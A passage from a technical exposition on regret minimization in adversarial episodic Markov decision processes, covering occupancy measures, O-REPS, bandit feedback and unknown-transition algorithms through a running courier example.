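which gives the probability that an agent following $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. For the courier it is a list of 120 numbers, one per road, each the chance of driving that road on a given day. They add up to 10 because the courier drives ten roads a day.

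A list of 120 nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure only if departures from every junction match arrivals:

$$\sum_a q(s_1,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_a q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, q(s',a') \quad \text{for } s \ne s_1.$$

These *flow constraints* are also sufficient. Any nonnegative table that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}.$$

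This policy produces the right frequencies in the first layer, and if the frequencies are right in one layer, the constraints make them right in the next.

In 2013, Zimin and Neu, in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, described the link between policies and occupancy measures as one-to-one. There is a small exception. At a junction that the policy never reaches, the formula gives 0/0, and any choice of road there leads to the same table. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) therefore treats all policies with the same occupancy measure as a single point. This loses nothing, because the expected loss depends only on the visits:

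$$V_k^\pi = \sum_{s,a} q^\pi(s,a)\,\ell_k(s,a) = \langle q^\pi, \ell_k \rangle .$$

If $q_k$ is the occupancy measure of the agent's policy in episode $k$ and $q^*$ is that of the best fixed policy, the regret is $\sum_k \langle q_k - q^*, \ell_k\rangle$. The flow constraints are linear, so the set $\Delta$ of all occupancy measures is a polytope, a convex set with flat sides. The courier's polytope has 80 dimensions because 40 equations constrain 120 numbers. As Neu, György and colleagues note in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, deterministic policies correspond to the corners of such a polytope, and a linear function always has a minimum at a corner. Learning in the MDP is therefore a case of *online linear optimization*, in which a learner repeatedly picks a point in a fixed convex set and then sees a linear loss function.

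The change of variables matters because the loss is not a convex function of the action probabilities. In the two-step day described earlier, one policy goes left for a total toll of 1.1, but would take the road with toll 0.6 if it reached the right-hand junction. The other goes right and takes the road with toll 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that goes right half the time and then always takes the cheaper road, because only the second policy visits that junction. Its expected toll is 0.85, the average of the two policies' tolls. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a policy that takes the more expensive road on half its visits to the junction, and its expected toll is 0.975.

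### The O-REPS update

O-REPS measures the distance between two tables by their *relative entropy*,

$$D(q \,\|\, q') = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a) \ln\frac{q(s,a)}{q'(s,a)} - \sum_{s,a}\big(q(s,a) - q'(s,a)\big),$$

which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. After each episode it solves

$$q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{q \in \Delta} \big\{ \eta \langle q, \ell_k \rangle + D(q \,\|\, q_k) \big\}.$$

The first term favours roads that had low losses today, and the second penalizes departures from the current plan. The name comes from Relative Entropy Policy Search, a 2010 method for ordinary reinforcement learning that sets a hard limit on the relative entropy of each change instead of penalizing it.

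One can carry out the update in two steps. Ignoring the flow constraints and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tilde q_{k+1}(s,a) = q_k(s,a)\, e^{-\eta \ell_k(s,a)},$$

a Hedge-like step that shrinks the entry of each road according to its toll. The result is usually not a possible travel plan, because a junction whose outgoing roads had high tolls now has fewer departures than arrivals. The second step projects the table back onto the polytope by choosing the $q \in \Delta$ with the smallest $D(q \,\|\, \tilde q_{k+1})$.

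For the projection, Zimin and Neu introduce a multiplier $v(s)$ for the flow constraint at each state and another for the requirement that each layer's entries sum to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$q_{k+1}(s,a) = \frac{q_k(s,a)}{Z_h(v)} \exp\!\Big( v(s) - \eta \ell_k(s,a) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big),$$

where $h$ is the layer of $s$, $Z_h(v)$ makes the layer sum to 1, and $v$ is zero at the start and after the last step. The right multipliers minimize $\sum_h \ln Z_h(v)$, a convex function without constraints. This is the *dual* problem. For the courier it has 39 unknowns, one for each junction except the depot.

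Each multiplier $v(s)$ acts as a penalty for arriving at junction $s$. The derivative of the dual function with respect to $v(s)$ equals departures from $s$ minus arrivals at $s$ under the candidate table. If arrivals exceed departures, a descent step raises $v(s)$, which makes the roads leading to $s$ less attractive and increases departures from it. The minimization stops when arrivals equal departures at every junction.

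Dividing each entry by the total for its state cancels $v(s)$ and $Z_h(v)$ and leaves the new policy:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s) \exp\!\Big( -\eta \ell_k(s,a) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big).$$

This has the same form as running Hedge in every state, with $v(s')/\eta$ in place of the value $V_k^{\pi_k}(s')$. A backward pass computes ordinary values from later layers alone, whereas the O-REPS multipliers depend on all layers together. Zimin and Neu left open whether the multipliers are always the better choice.

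### The regret bound

Since $\eta \ell_k = \ln(q_k/\tilde q_{k+1})$, writing out the definition of relative entropy gives the identity

$$\eta \langle q_k - q^*, \ell_k \rangle = D(q^* \| q_k) - D(q^* \| \tilde q_{k+1}) + D(q_k \| \tilde q_{k+1}).$$

Projecting onto a convex set never increases the relative entropy from a point of that set, so $D(q^* \| q_{k+1}) \le D(q^* \| \tilde q_{k+1})$. After this replacement the first two terms telescope over the episodes, and

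$$R_K \le \frac{D(q^* \| q_1)}{\eta} + \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{k=1}^K D(q_k \| \tilde q_{k+1}).$$

The last sum is the stability term. Each part of it satisfies

$$D(q_k \| \tilde q_{k+1}) = \sum_{s,a} q_k(s,a)\big(e^{-\eta \ell_k(s,a)} - 1 + \eta \ell_k(s,a)\big) \le \eta^2 \sum_{s,a} q_k(s,a)\, \ell_k(s,a)^2 \le \eta^2 H,$$

because losses are at most 1 and the visits sum to $H$.

The remaining term depends on the starting point. Let $u$ be the table that spreads each layer evenly over its $S_h A$ state-action pairs, where $S_h$ is the number of states in layer $h$, and let $q_1$ be its projection onto $\Delta$. Then

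$$D(q^* \| q_1) \le D(q^* \| u) \le \sum_{h=1}^H \ln(S_h A) \le H \ln\frac{SA}{H}.$$

Zimin and Neu start from the policy that picks every action with equal probability, but the bound on relative entropy in their proof does not hold for that choice. If one wrong turn takes the courier off the main road permanently, a courier following the uniform policy drives the tenth stretch of that road with probability $3^{-10}$. The relative entropy of a comparator that stays on the road is then $55 \ln 3 \approx 60$, which exceeds the proof's bound of $10 \ln 12 \approx 25$. Starting from the projected table fixes the proof.

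Together,

$$R_K \le \frac{H \ln(SA/H)}{\eta} + \eta H K, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_K \le 2H\sqrt{K \ln\frac{SA}{H}}$$

with $\eta = \sqrt{\ln(SA/H)/K}$. For the courier this is about 3,150, or 0.32 a day. It becomes smaller than the maximum possible loss after about 10 days, compared with 22 for Hedge over policies. The inequality $e^{-x} - 1 + x \le x^2/2$ would halve the stability term and lower the figure to about 2,230.

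The methods so far differ in how they trade the cost of starting without information against the cost of overreacting:

| Method | Starting term | Stability term | Courier's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge over policies | $S \ln A / \eta$ | $\eta H^2 K / 8$ | 4,690 |
| Hedge at every state | $H \ln A / \eta$ | $\eta H^3 K / 8$ | 7,410 |
| Softened local update (Li and Tsuchiya) | $H \ln A / \eta$ | $\eta H^2 K / 8$ | 2,340 |
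| O-REPS | $H \ln(SA/H) / \eta$ | $\eta H K$ | 3,150 |

The stability term of O-REPS has the smallest power of $H$ because it counts each loss once, at the state-action pair where the learner incurs it, and weights that loss by how often the learner visits the pair.

The idea also helps when the process never restarts. Zimin and Neu state that combining their analysis with that of MDP-E gives regret of order $\sqrt{\tau T}$ up to logarithmic factors, under the same mixing assumption. This bound is smaller than MDP-E's by a factor of $\tau^{3/2}$.

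### How much regret is unavoidable

Zimin and Neu also argued that their bound cannot be improved much. They describe an MDP made of $S/H$ parallel chains, each a sequence of $H$ separate choices among $A$ actions, and state that no algorithm can guarantee regret below $0.03\,H\sqrt{K \ln(SA)}$. They only sketch the argument, which follows a proof in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization* (Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012).

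A single chain shows where the factor $H$ comes from. Suppose the courier passes the same ten junctions every day, and a separate fair coin flip sets each road's toll to 0 or 1. Over the 10,000 days, any strategy has an expected loss of 5,000 at each junction, but the road with the lowest total toll of the three there loses about 42 less on average. Every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of about 420 over the ten junctions.

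The 2013 statement cannot hold for maps of every size, however. The bound for the softened local update, $\sqrt{H^3 K \ln A/2}$, does not contain $S$, so on a sufficiently enormous map it would be smaller than the claimed minimum. The lower bound by Schlisselberg and colleagues has the correct limits. As stated earlier, it is of order

$$H\sqrt{K \min\{H \log A,\ \log(SA/H)\}}.$$

In this construction, the MDP is a tree for the first $n$ steps, so each of the $A^n$ action sequences leads to its own state. Each of these states starts a separate chain through the remaining $H - n$ layers, where actions have no effect. In each episode, a separate coin flip for each chain sets the loss at every step along it to either 0 or 1. The agent thus faces $A^n$ unrelated options with losses between 0 and $H-n$, and the standard regret lower bound for such problems is of order $(H-n)\sqrt{K n \ln A}$.

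The adversary wants $n$ to be large, but two things limit it. Corridors must stay long enough to carry large losses, so $n$ is at most $H/2$. Each corridor also uses one state per layer, so there can be at most $S/H$ of them. These limits produce the two terms in the minimum. (If there are too few states for even one branching, a plain choice among $A$ actions gives the bound.)

O-REPS matches the lower bound up to constants when $\log(SA/H) \le H \log A$. VOPO and the softened local update have the same rate as each other, and both match the bound up to constants in the opposite case. For the courier, the condition stops holding at nearly 200,000 junctions. Without random diversions, ten choices among three roads can lead to at most 29,524 junctions, so the opposite case arises only when random transitions can take the agent to a very large number of states.

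### What bandit feedback costs

All these bounds assume that the toll company publishes the full list. If the courier has only the ten receipts from the day's route, O-REPS can still run on estimated losses:

$$\hat \ell_k(s,a) = \begin{cases} \ell_k(s,a)/q_k(s,a) & \text{if the agent visited } (s,a) \text{ in episode } k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This *importance-weighted* estimate is correct on average. If the courier drives a road one day in twenty, the estimate is twenty times the road's toll on that day and zero on the others. The agent can compute the probability it divides by because it knows the dynamics and its own policy.

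The proof changes only in the stability term, which now contains $q_k(s,a)\,\hat\ell_k(s,a)^2$. The estimate is nonzero with probability $q_k(s,a)$, and its square is then $\ell_k(s,a)^2/q_k(s,a)^2$, so the expected value of the product is $\ell_k(s,a)^2 \le 1$. Each of the $SA$ pairs can contribute this much, however rarely the agent visits it, and the sum is at most $SA$ instead of $H$. The bound becomes

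$$R_K \le 2\sqrt{H S A K \ln\frac{SA}{H}},$$

or about 10,900 for the courier. It is larger than the full-information bound by a factor of $\sqrt{SA/H} = \sqrt{12}$, the square root of the ratio between the 120 published tolls and the 10 on the receipts. It takes about 119 days to become smaller than the maximum possible loss. For Exp3 over whole policies, the additional factor was 3.5 billion.

Zimin and Neu state a lower bound of $0.04\sqrt{HSAK}$ for this setting, so the rate is again tight up to a logarithm. Bandit feedback is harder for local methods because their estimates vary most at states that the learner rarely visits, while the value-difference identity weights each state by the comparator's visits. Early analyses therefore assumed that every policy reaches every state with probability at least some $\alpha$, and their bounds grew with $1/\alpha$. For processes that never restart,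 Neu and colleagues made a similar assumption about long-run visit frequencies and obtained regret of order $\sqrt{T}\ln T$. O-REPS needs no such assumption because its stability term uses the learner's own visits. Exploration bonuses later removed the assumption for local methods in the episodic setting. VOPO achieves regret of order $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ up to logarithms, still a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ above O-REPS.

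### Bandit feedback with unknown dynamics

Without the transition probabilities, the agent cannot compute the flow constraints or the divisor in the loss estimate. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced UOB-REPS, which addresses both problems.

UOB-REPS works with tables $q(s,a,s')$ that also record the next state. A nonnegative table corresponds to some policy under some transition probabilities if its entries in each layer sum to 1 and the frequency of arriving at each intermediate state equals the frequency of leaving it. Both the policy and the transition probabilities can then be computed from the table by division. UOB-REPS keeps a *confidence set* of all transition probabilities compatible with the agent's observations so far, and optimizes over the tables whose transition probabilities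 lie in this set.

To estimate the loss, the algorithm divides the observed loss by an *upper occupancy bound*, the largest probability of visiting $(s,a)$ under any transition probabilities in the confidence set. A small constant added to the divisor limits the size of the estimates. Suppose the courier's data put the chance of driving a road between 0.05 and 0.2, the true chance is 0.1, and the toll is 0.6. Dividing by 0.2 gives an estimate of 3 on days when the courier drives the road and 0 on other days, which averages 0.3. The road seems cheaper than it is, so the courier keeps trying it until the interval narrows. Dividing by 0.05 would give an average of 1.2 and could make the courier avoid a good road for a long time. Jin and colleagues note that a bandit algorithm from a second 2019 paper by Rosenberg and Mansour divided by its current guess of the probability, which could be too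 high or too low, and that its regret bound grew like $K^{3/4}$.

With high probability, the regret of UOB-REPS is of order $HS\sqrt{AK}$ up to logarithmic factors. Most of this comes from errors in the estimated dynamics, while the online optimization contributes only order $\sqrt{HSAK}$. The rate equals that of UC-O-REPS, an earlier method for unknown dynamics with full information. For the courier, the bound is about 69,000 even without constants and logarithms. Since the courier can lose at most 100,000 over 10,000 days, the guarantee is weak at that horizon.

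The known lower bound is $H\sqrt{SAK}$, and Jin and colleagues posed closing the remaining gap of $\sqrt S$ as an open problem. It stood until November 2026, when *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proved a bound of order $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}$, again up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound in $S$, $A$ and $K$ but has a higher power of $H$. It improves on UOB-REPS only when $S$ exceeds about $H^3$, or 1,000 junctions for ten-step days.

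The algorithm updates each state separately and estimates how often a policy visits a road from episodes that come after the agent has used it. Later episodes use different policies, but the ratio of a path's probabilities under two policies depends only on their action probabilities, because the unknown transition probabilities cancel. The agent accepts each later episode with a probability proportional to this ratio, so the accepted episodes are distributed as if the old policy had produced them. The wait until an accepted episode uses the road again estimates one over its visit probability. Meanwhile, the agent keeps updating its policy, as if the losses were arriving late. The policies must change slowly enough for the ratios to stay below 2, and an exploration bonus handles roads visited too rarely to estimate in that time.

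### Joint and local updates compared

The relative entropy in O-REPS splits into two parts:

$$D(q \| q_k) = \sum_s q(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} + \sum_s q(s) \ln\frac{q(s)}{q_k(s)}.$$

The first part penalizes changes in the action probabilities, and the second penalizes changes in how often the agent visits each state. Li and Tsuchiya show that their softened local update solves the global O-REPS problem with only the first part kept as the penalty. This problem splits into a small problem at each state, and a single backward pass solves them all with explicit formulas.

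The second part explains the differences in the table of bounds. It adds $S$ to the starting term, because the agent must learn which states to visit as well as what to do there. But it keeps the visits steadier, which removes a factor of $H$ from the stability term. It also ties all layers together, so one backward pass no longer suffices. *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) criticizes O-REPS-type methods for this, because they must solve a high-dimensional convex program in every episode and have no explicit formula for the next policy.

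This is no obstacle for the courier's 39 multipliers. Rosenberg and Mansour reduced the update to a convex problem with only nonnegativity constraints, even for UC-O-REPS, which handles unknown dynamics. They also used the joint formulation for performance criteria that are convex rather than linear in the visit frequencies.

The difficulty grows with the size of the map. With a million junctions, the agent would have to solve for about a million interlinked multipliers every evening. A local method that stores its action-values in a table must also go through the whole map, but its policy depends only on sums of past action-values. If a formula with a few parameters describes those values, the agent can compute its action probabilities at each junction when it gets there, without a table.

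Occupancy methods need a different kind of compression. In *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026) replace the table with the expected values of $d$ known features at each step, so a policy becomes a point with $dH$ coordinates regardless of the number of states. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but Kulkarni and colleagues point out that it calls an optimization routine at least on the order of $K^2$ times over $K$ episodes, or on the order of 100 million times for 10,000 episodes.

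## Learning when the transition probabilities are unknown

Every full-information method so far uses the map's transition probabilities, whatever the map's size. Now suppose the courier is new to the district. The toll company still publishes all 120 tolls every evening, but nobody publishes the diversion probabilities. The courier learns where a road leads only by driving it, and so sees 120 tolls but just 10 destinations each day.

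When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can no longer ignore its own path, which is its only evidence about them and depends on its choices. Suppose a road leads to a low-loss part of town nine times out of ten, but a courier's first two trips on it both end in a diversion to a high-loss part, as happens to one new courier in a hundred. A courier who trusts the resulting estimate has no reason to use the road again, so the estimate never improves and the regret grows by the same amount every day. The evening lists cannot correct the mistake because they contain no information about where roads lead, so the agent has to explore.

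### How much regret is unavoidable

Having to explore adds to the regret even if the losses never change and the agent knows them. Suppose that on a suitable map the courier can reach any one of $N$ roads in the first half of the day, where $N$ is proportional to $SA$. Each road leads at random to one of two districts, where the courier stays for the rest of the day. Travel is free in one district, and every road in the other has a toll of 1. The chance of reaching the free district is $1/2$ for every road except one, where it is $1/2 + \varepsilon$. The courier can test only one of these roads per day.

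Telling a chance of $1/2 + \varepsilon$ from a chance of $1/2$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trips, so testing all the roads takes on the order of $N/\varepsilon^2$ days. If $\varepsilon$ is a small multiple of $\sqrt{N/K}$, this is more than the $K$ days available. The courier then takes a wrong road on a large share of the days, at an expected cost of $\varepsilon H/2$ each time. The total is of order

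$$H\sqrt{SAK},$$

which is the standard lower bound for unknown dynamics. Schlisselberg and colleagues take it from a 2021 paper by Domingues and co-authors.

For the courier, the expression is about 11,000, compared with about 3,500 for $\sqrt{HSAK}$, the expression for bandit feedback with known dynamics. So in the worst case, a courier who sees every toll but has no map is worse off than one who has a map but sees only the tolls on the roads taken. This is because a single toll is at most 1, but a road's destination can affect the tolls for the rest of the day.

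### Visit counts, confidence sets and epochs

Let $N_k(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ before episode $k$, and let $N_k(s,a,s')$ be the number of those visits that led to $s'$. The natural estimate of the transition probability is the observed frequency

$$\bar P_k(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N_k(s,a,s')}{\max\{1, N_k(s,a)\}}.$$

Rosenberg and Mansour include in their confidence set every $\tilde P$ that satisfies

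$$\sum_{s'} \big|\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P_k(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \varepsilon_k(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2 S_{h+1} \ln(KSA/\delta)}{\max\{1, N_k(s,a)\}}}$$

for every state $s$, in whichever layer $h$ it lies, and every action $a$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true transition probabilities belong to the set from the first episode to the last.

The set shrinks slowly. If the next layer has four junctions and $\delta = 0.01$, the radius $\varepsilon_k$ is about 1.2 after 100 trips on a road and 0.39 after 1,000. The distance between two distributions is at most 2. In 10,000 days the courier averages 833 trips on each road.

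The agent divides time into *epochs* and updates the set only at the start of each one. A new epoch starts when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The count for each pair can double only about $\log_2 K$ times, so there are at most about $SA\log_2(2K)$ epochs, or 1,700 for the courier. The model stays fixed within an epoch, which later proofs rely on, and the estimate for each pair always uses at least about half of the visits so far.

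### Noise and optimism: FPOP

Neu, György and Szepesvári (2012) introduced the first algorithm for this setting, "follow the perturbed optimistic policy" (FPOP), in *The adversarial stochastic shortest path problem with unknown transition probabilities*. FPOP extends the noise-based alternative to MDP-E. It adds noise to the summed loss of each state-action pair, finds the policy and the transition function in the confidence set that together give the lowest total loss, and follows that policy for one episode.

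An extended backward pass does this search. For each road, it moves as much probability as the confidence set allows from next junctions with high remaining losses to the one with the lowest. This optimism makes roads that the courier has rarely driven look better than the data suggest.

The regret of FPOP is at most of order $HSA\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Refined Analysis of FPL for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Dong, 2020) proves a tighter bound of $HS\sqrt{AK}$ for the same algorithm. Both proofs compare the agent with an imaginary one that has already seen the current episode's losses. The imaginary agent has small regret, so the main task is to bound how often the two would act differently. The original proof does this by comparing the distribution of the noisy cumulative losses before and after the current episode's losses are added, and this distribution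 has $SA$ dimensions.

Wang and Dong noticed that only the resulting policy matters, and that a backward pass determines it one state at a time. With all other noise held fixed, the learner chooses an action in a given state exactly when that action's own noise passes a threshold. One episode's losses move the threshold only slightly, however many actions other states have.

### UC-O-REPS and its enlarged polytope

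UC-O-REPS, which Rosenberg and Mansour published in 2019, reached the rate $HS\sqrt{AK}$ first. It extends O-REPS to the tables $q(s,a,s')$ that UOB-REPS later took over. In episode $k$ the table implies a policy $\pi_k$ and transition probabilities $P_k$, which must lie in the confidence set. With $q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} q(s,a,s')$, this requirement reads

$$\sum_{s'} \big| q(s,a,s') - \bar P_k(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s,a) \big| \le \varepsilon_k(s,a)\, q(s,a).$$

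Splitting the absolute values gives linear constraints, so the admissible tables still form a polytope. With high probability, this polytope contains every true occupancy measure, along with many tables that no policy can produce in the real environment. The algorithm makes the O-REPS update over the enlarged polytope and then follows the resulting policy $\pi_k$ in the real environment.

Write $V_k^{P_k,\pi_k}$ for the expected loss that the table itself predicts. The regret splits into two sums:

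$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_k^{\pi_k} - V_k^{P_k,\pi_k}\big) + \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_k^{P_k,\pi_k} - V_k^{\pi^*}\big).$$

The second sum is the regret the online learner would have if its own predictions were correct. The O-REPS proof requires the comparator's table to be available in every episode, which holds because all the enlarged polytopes contain it. The sum is at most $2H\sqrt{2K\ln(SA/H)}$, or about 4,460 for the courier.

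The sum of prediction errors is much larger. Let $\xi_k(s,a)$ be the total absolute difference between $P_k(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and the true probabilities, which is at most $2\varepsilon_k(s,a)$. An error at one road misplaces at most that much probability, and the rest of the day has a loss of at most $H$, so

$$V_k^{\pi_k} - V_k^{P_k,\pi_k} \le H \sum_{s,a} q^{\pi_k}(s,a)\, \xi_k(s,a).$$

On the $n$th visit to a pair in layer $h$, the error $\xi_k$ is of order $\sqrt{S_{h+1}/n}$. Since $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ is at most $2\sqrt{n}$, the errors over the first $n$ visits to that pair add up to order $\sqrt{S_{h+1} n}$. The total for layer $h$ is largest when its $K$ visits are spread evenly over its $S_h A$ pairs, which gives order $\sqrt{S_{h+1} S_h A K}$. Summing over the layers gives at most order $S\sqrt{AK}$, and multiplying by the factor $H$ in front gives the rate $HS\sqrt{AK}$.

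With its constant and logarithm included, the bound on expected regret is $25\,HS\sqrt{AK\ln K}$. The courier would have to drive for about 53 million days before this bound fell below the maximum possible loss.

### Where the second factor of $\sqrt S$ comes from

This rate exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$. The lower bound already contains one $\sqrt S$ because the agent must learn $SA$ separate transition distributions, one for each state-action pair. The additional factor comes from the $S_{h+1}$ in the radius of the confidence set, which is there so that the bound holds even for the worst possible arrangement of losses after the next step.

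For example, suppose a road leads to each of 100 junctions with equal probability, and the remaining tolls from those junctions lie between 0 and 10. After 10,000 trips, each estimated probability is off by about 0.0008, and the absolute errors add up to about 0.08. If the remaining toll is 10 wherever the estimate is too low and 0 wherever it is too high, the courier misjudges the expected remaining toll by 0.4. If the remaining tolls were fixed before the trips, the errors mostly cancel, and the courier is typically off by 0.05 or less. In general, the worst-case error is of order $H\sqrt{S_{h+1}/N}$, and the error when the tolls are fixed in advance is of order $H/\sqrt{N}$.

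A finer confidence set can help in some MDPs. Li and Tsuchiya, following Jin and colleagues, bound the error of each transition probability separately, with a tighter bound for small probabilities. If an action can lead to only two states, its total error after $N$ observations is then of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, however many states the next layer has. The factor $\sqrt{S_{h+1}}$ returns when actions can lead to almost any state in the next layer.

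Algorithms for fixed losses have exploited the cancellation since 2017, when Azar, Osband and Munos attained the rate $H\sqrt{SAK}$. With fixed losses, the only value function that matters is that of the optimal policy, which does not depend on the agent's trajectories. The agent's estimated values do depend on them, but they approach the optimal values as the data accumulate. In each episode, the agent follows the best policy in an optimistic model, so its loss exceeds the optimum by no more than the uncertainty along its path. The remaining term is the error in the transitions multiplied by the gap between the estimated and optimal value functions, and both factors shrink.

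When the losses change, one step of this argument fails, because the learner's values need not approach the comparator's in any single episode. The comparator's value function $V_k^{\pi^*}$ also changes every episode, but this alone does little harm because, against an oblivious adversary, there are only $K$ such functions and none depends on the data.

In the earlier example, the tolls alternate between odd and even days. A comparator that always takes the first road has loss 0 on odd days and 10 on even days, while a learner that mixes the first two roads equally has loss 5 every day. Their total losses are equal, but their daily losses always differ by 5, and this gap doesn't shrink as the learner gains experience. Hedge bounds only the total difference between learner and comparator, but the fixed-loss analysis needs the difference to be small in every episode and at every state.

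### Restarting policy optimization

In *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz removed the second $\sqrt S$ from the regret bound. They suggest that earlier work treated too much of the problem as adversarial, because it guarded the transition estimates against arbitrary errors even though those errors are purely random. Their algorithm, APO-MVP (Adversarial Policy Optimization based on Monotonic Value Propagation), uses worst-case reasoning only for the losses.

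Within an epoch, APO-MVP treats the estimated transition probabilities as true and runs a Hedge-like rule in every state. To encourage exploration, it subtracts from each loss a discount of order $H/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, capped at $H$. (The paper uses rewards and adds a bonus.) At the end of the epoch, it updates the estimates and restarts the rule in every state. Because the estimates and discounts stay fixed within an epoch, any online learning rule with a standard regret guarantee can replace the Hedge-like rule.

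The restarts multiply the regret by about $\sqrt{SA}$, a factor already in the lower bound. This is because, if the $m$ epochs have lengths $E_1, \dots, E_m$, the square roots of the lengths add up to at most $\sqrt{mK}$, and $m$ is of order $SA\log K$.

The horizon is where APO-MVP loses ground. Algorithms for fixed losses usually clip their estimated values to the range from 0 to $H$, but clipping would invalidate the value-difference identity. Without it, discounts of up to $H$ at each of $H$ steps can stretch the estimated values to order $H^2$. Each copy of Hedge then has regret of order $H^2\sqrt{E}$ over an epoch of length $E$, and the comparator passes $H$ copies. The total is of order

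$$\sqrt{H^6 SAK}.$$

(The paper counts states per step, so it writes $H^7$.) This improves on UC-O-REPS only if $S$ exceeds $H^4$, which is 10,000 junctions when each day has ten steps. Tiapkin and colleagues suspected that some form of clipping could remove a factor of $H$.

As Kulkarni and colleagues note, this closed the gap in $S$ for full information. But the result requires an oblivious adversary. If the losses can depend on the agent's earlier trips, the comparator's value function is no longer independent of the data. The agent must then use the larger confidence radius, which brings back the factor $\sqrt{S}$. UC-O-REPS already uses that radius, so its guarantee also holds against an adaptive adversary.

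### The 2026 reduction

Schlisselberg and colleagues keep the epochs and restarts but change the discount and the algorithm that runs inside each epoch. Their *reduction* turns an algorithm for known dynamics (the inner algorithm) into one for unknown dynamics.

1. At the start of an epoch, the agent estimates the transitions at each state-action pair from its first 1, 2, 4, 8 or more visits, using the largest power of two available.
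2. In each episode, it runs the inner algorithm as if this estimate $\bar P$ were the truth, on the discounted losses $\ell_k - b$.
3. It follows the resulting policy in the real environment and records the path.
4. When the visits to some pair reach the next power of two, it starts a new epoch and restarts the inner algorithm.

Let $\bar V_k^\pi$ be the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in the estimated model, and $\bar B_k^\pi$ the expected total of the discounts $b$ that it collects there. The regret in episode $k$ is then exactly

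$$V_k^{\pi_k} - V_k^{\pi^*} = \underbrace{\bar V_k^{\pi^*} - \bar B_k^{\pi^*} - V_k^{\pi^*}}_{\text{pessimism}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar V_k^{\pi_k} - \bar B_k^{\pi_k}\big) - \big(\bar V_k^{\pi^*} - \bar B_k^{\pi^*}\big)}_{\text{online regret}} + \underbrace{\bar B_k^{\pi_k}}_{\text{discounts}} + \underbrace{V_k^{\pi_k} - \bar V_k^{\pi_k}}_{\text{model error}}.$$

The pessimism term is positive when the comparator performs worse in the discounted model than in the true MDP. The inner algorithm controls the online regret, because this regret is measured entirely within the estimated model. APO-MVP's proof uses the same decomposition.

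### The quasi-optimistic discount

Full optimism would make the pessimism term zero or negative, but it requires the discount at each pair to cover the likely error in the comparator's remaining loss. This error is about $\sqrt{6Lv/N}$, where $L = \log(SAK)$ and $v$ is the variance of that loss over the possible next states. The agent cannot compute $v$ because it does not know the comparator. Algorithms for fixed losses use the variance of their own estimated values instead, but the odd-even example rules that out here.

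The 2026 paper uses a discount without any variance in it:

$$b(s,a) = \min\Big\{ \frac{\beta}{\max\{N(s,a),1\}},\ H \Big\}.$$

It adapts an idea called *quasi-optimism*, which Lee and Oh introduced for fixed losses in 2025. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{6Lv}{N}} \le \frac{\beta}{2N} + \frac{3Lv}{\beta}.$$

Half of the discount covers the first part on the right, but the second part is left uncovered, so the comparator can look slightly worse than it is. By the law of total variance, the variances $v$ along the comparator's route add up to at most order $H^2$, so the pessimism term is at most $6H^2L/\beta$ per episode. The variance appears only in the proof, so the agent never has to estimate it.

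A larger $\beta$ reduces the pessimism but increases the regret from exploration. The discounts on one pair add up like $\beta(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots)$, so the total over all pairs is of order $SA\beta\log K$. Choosing $\beta$ near $H\sqrt{K/(SA)}$ balances the two sources of regret at $H\sqrt{SAK}$, up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound. The older discount of order $H/\sqrt N$ adds up to $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, so even a perfect inner algorithm could not have reached the lower bound with it.

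The estimated model also applies its errors to values that already contain errors from later layers. To cover these second-order effects, $\beta$ must be at least of order $H^3S$, and the theorem adds $48H^3S\log(SAK)$ to it. With this addition, each road's discount in the courier example stays at its cap of $H$ until the road has had about 2.7 million trips. Over 10,000 days all roads would therefore have the same discount, which has no effect on the courier's choices, so the algorithm would do no deliberate exploration.

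### Regret inside the estimated model

The inner algorithm is VOPO, whose own stability-matching bonus works alongside the exploration discount $b$. Each restart repeats the starting term $H\ln A/\eta$, and there are at most about $SA\log K$ epochs. The stability term is of order $\eta H^2K$ in total. The best learning rate gives

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}$$

up to logarithms, a factor of $\sqrt{H^3}$ below APO-MVP. VOPO's sharper known-dynamics bound accounts for a factor of $\sqrt H$. The other factor of $H$ comes from the treatment of the large discounts. A standard analysis rescales all losses to a range of 1 and then multiplies the regret by the original range of about $H$. VOPO's stability term depends on the squares of the discounted losses that the learner meets on its route, and large discounts sit only on roads that it rarely takes. If $\eta$ is at most $1/(12H(H+1))$, the discounts add no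 more to the stability term than their own total, which the regret split already includes.

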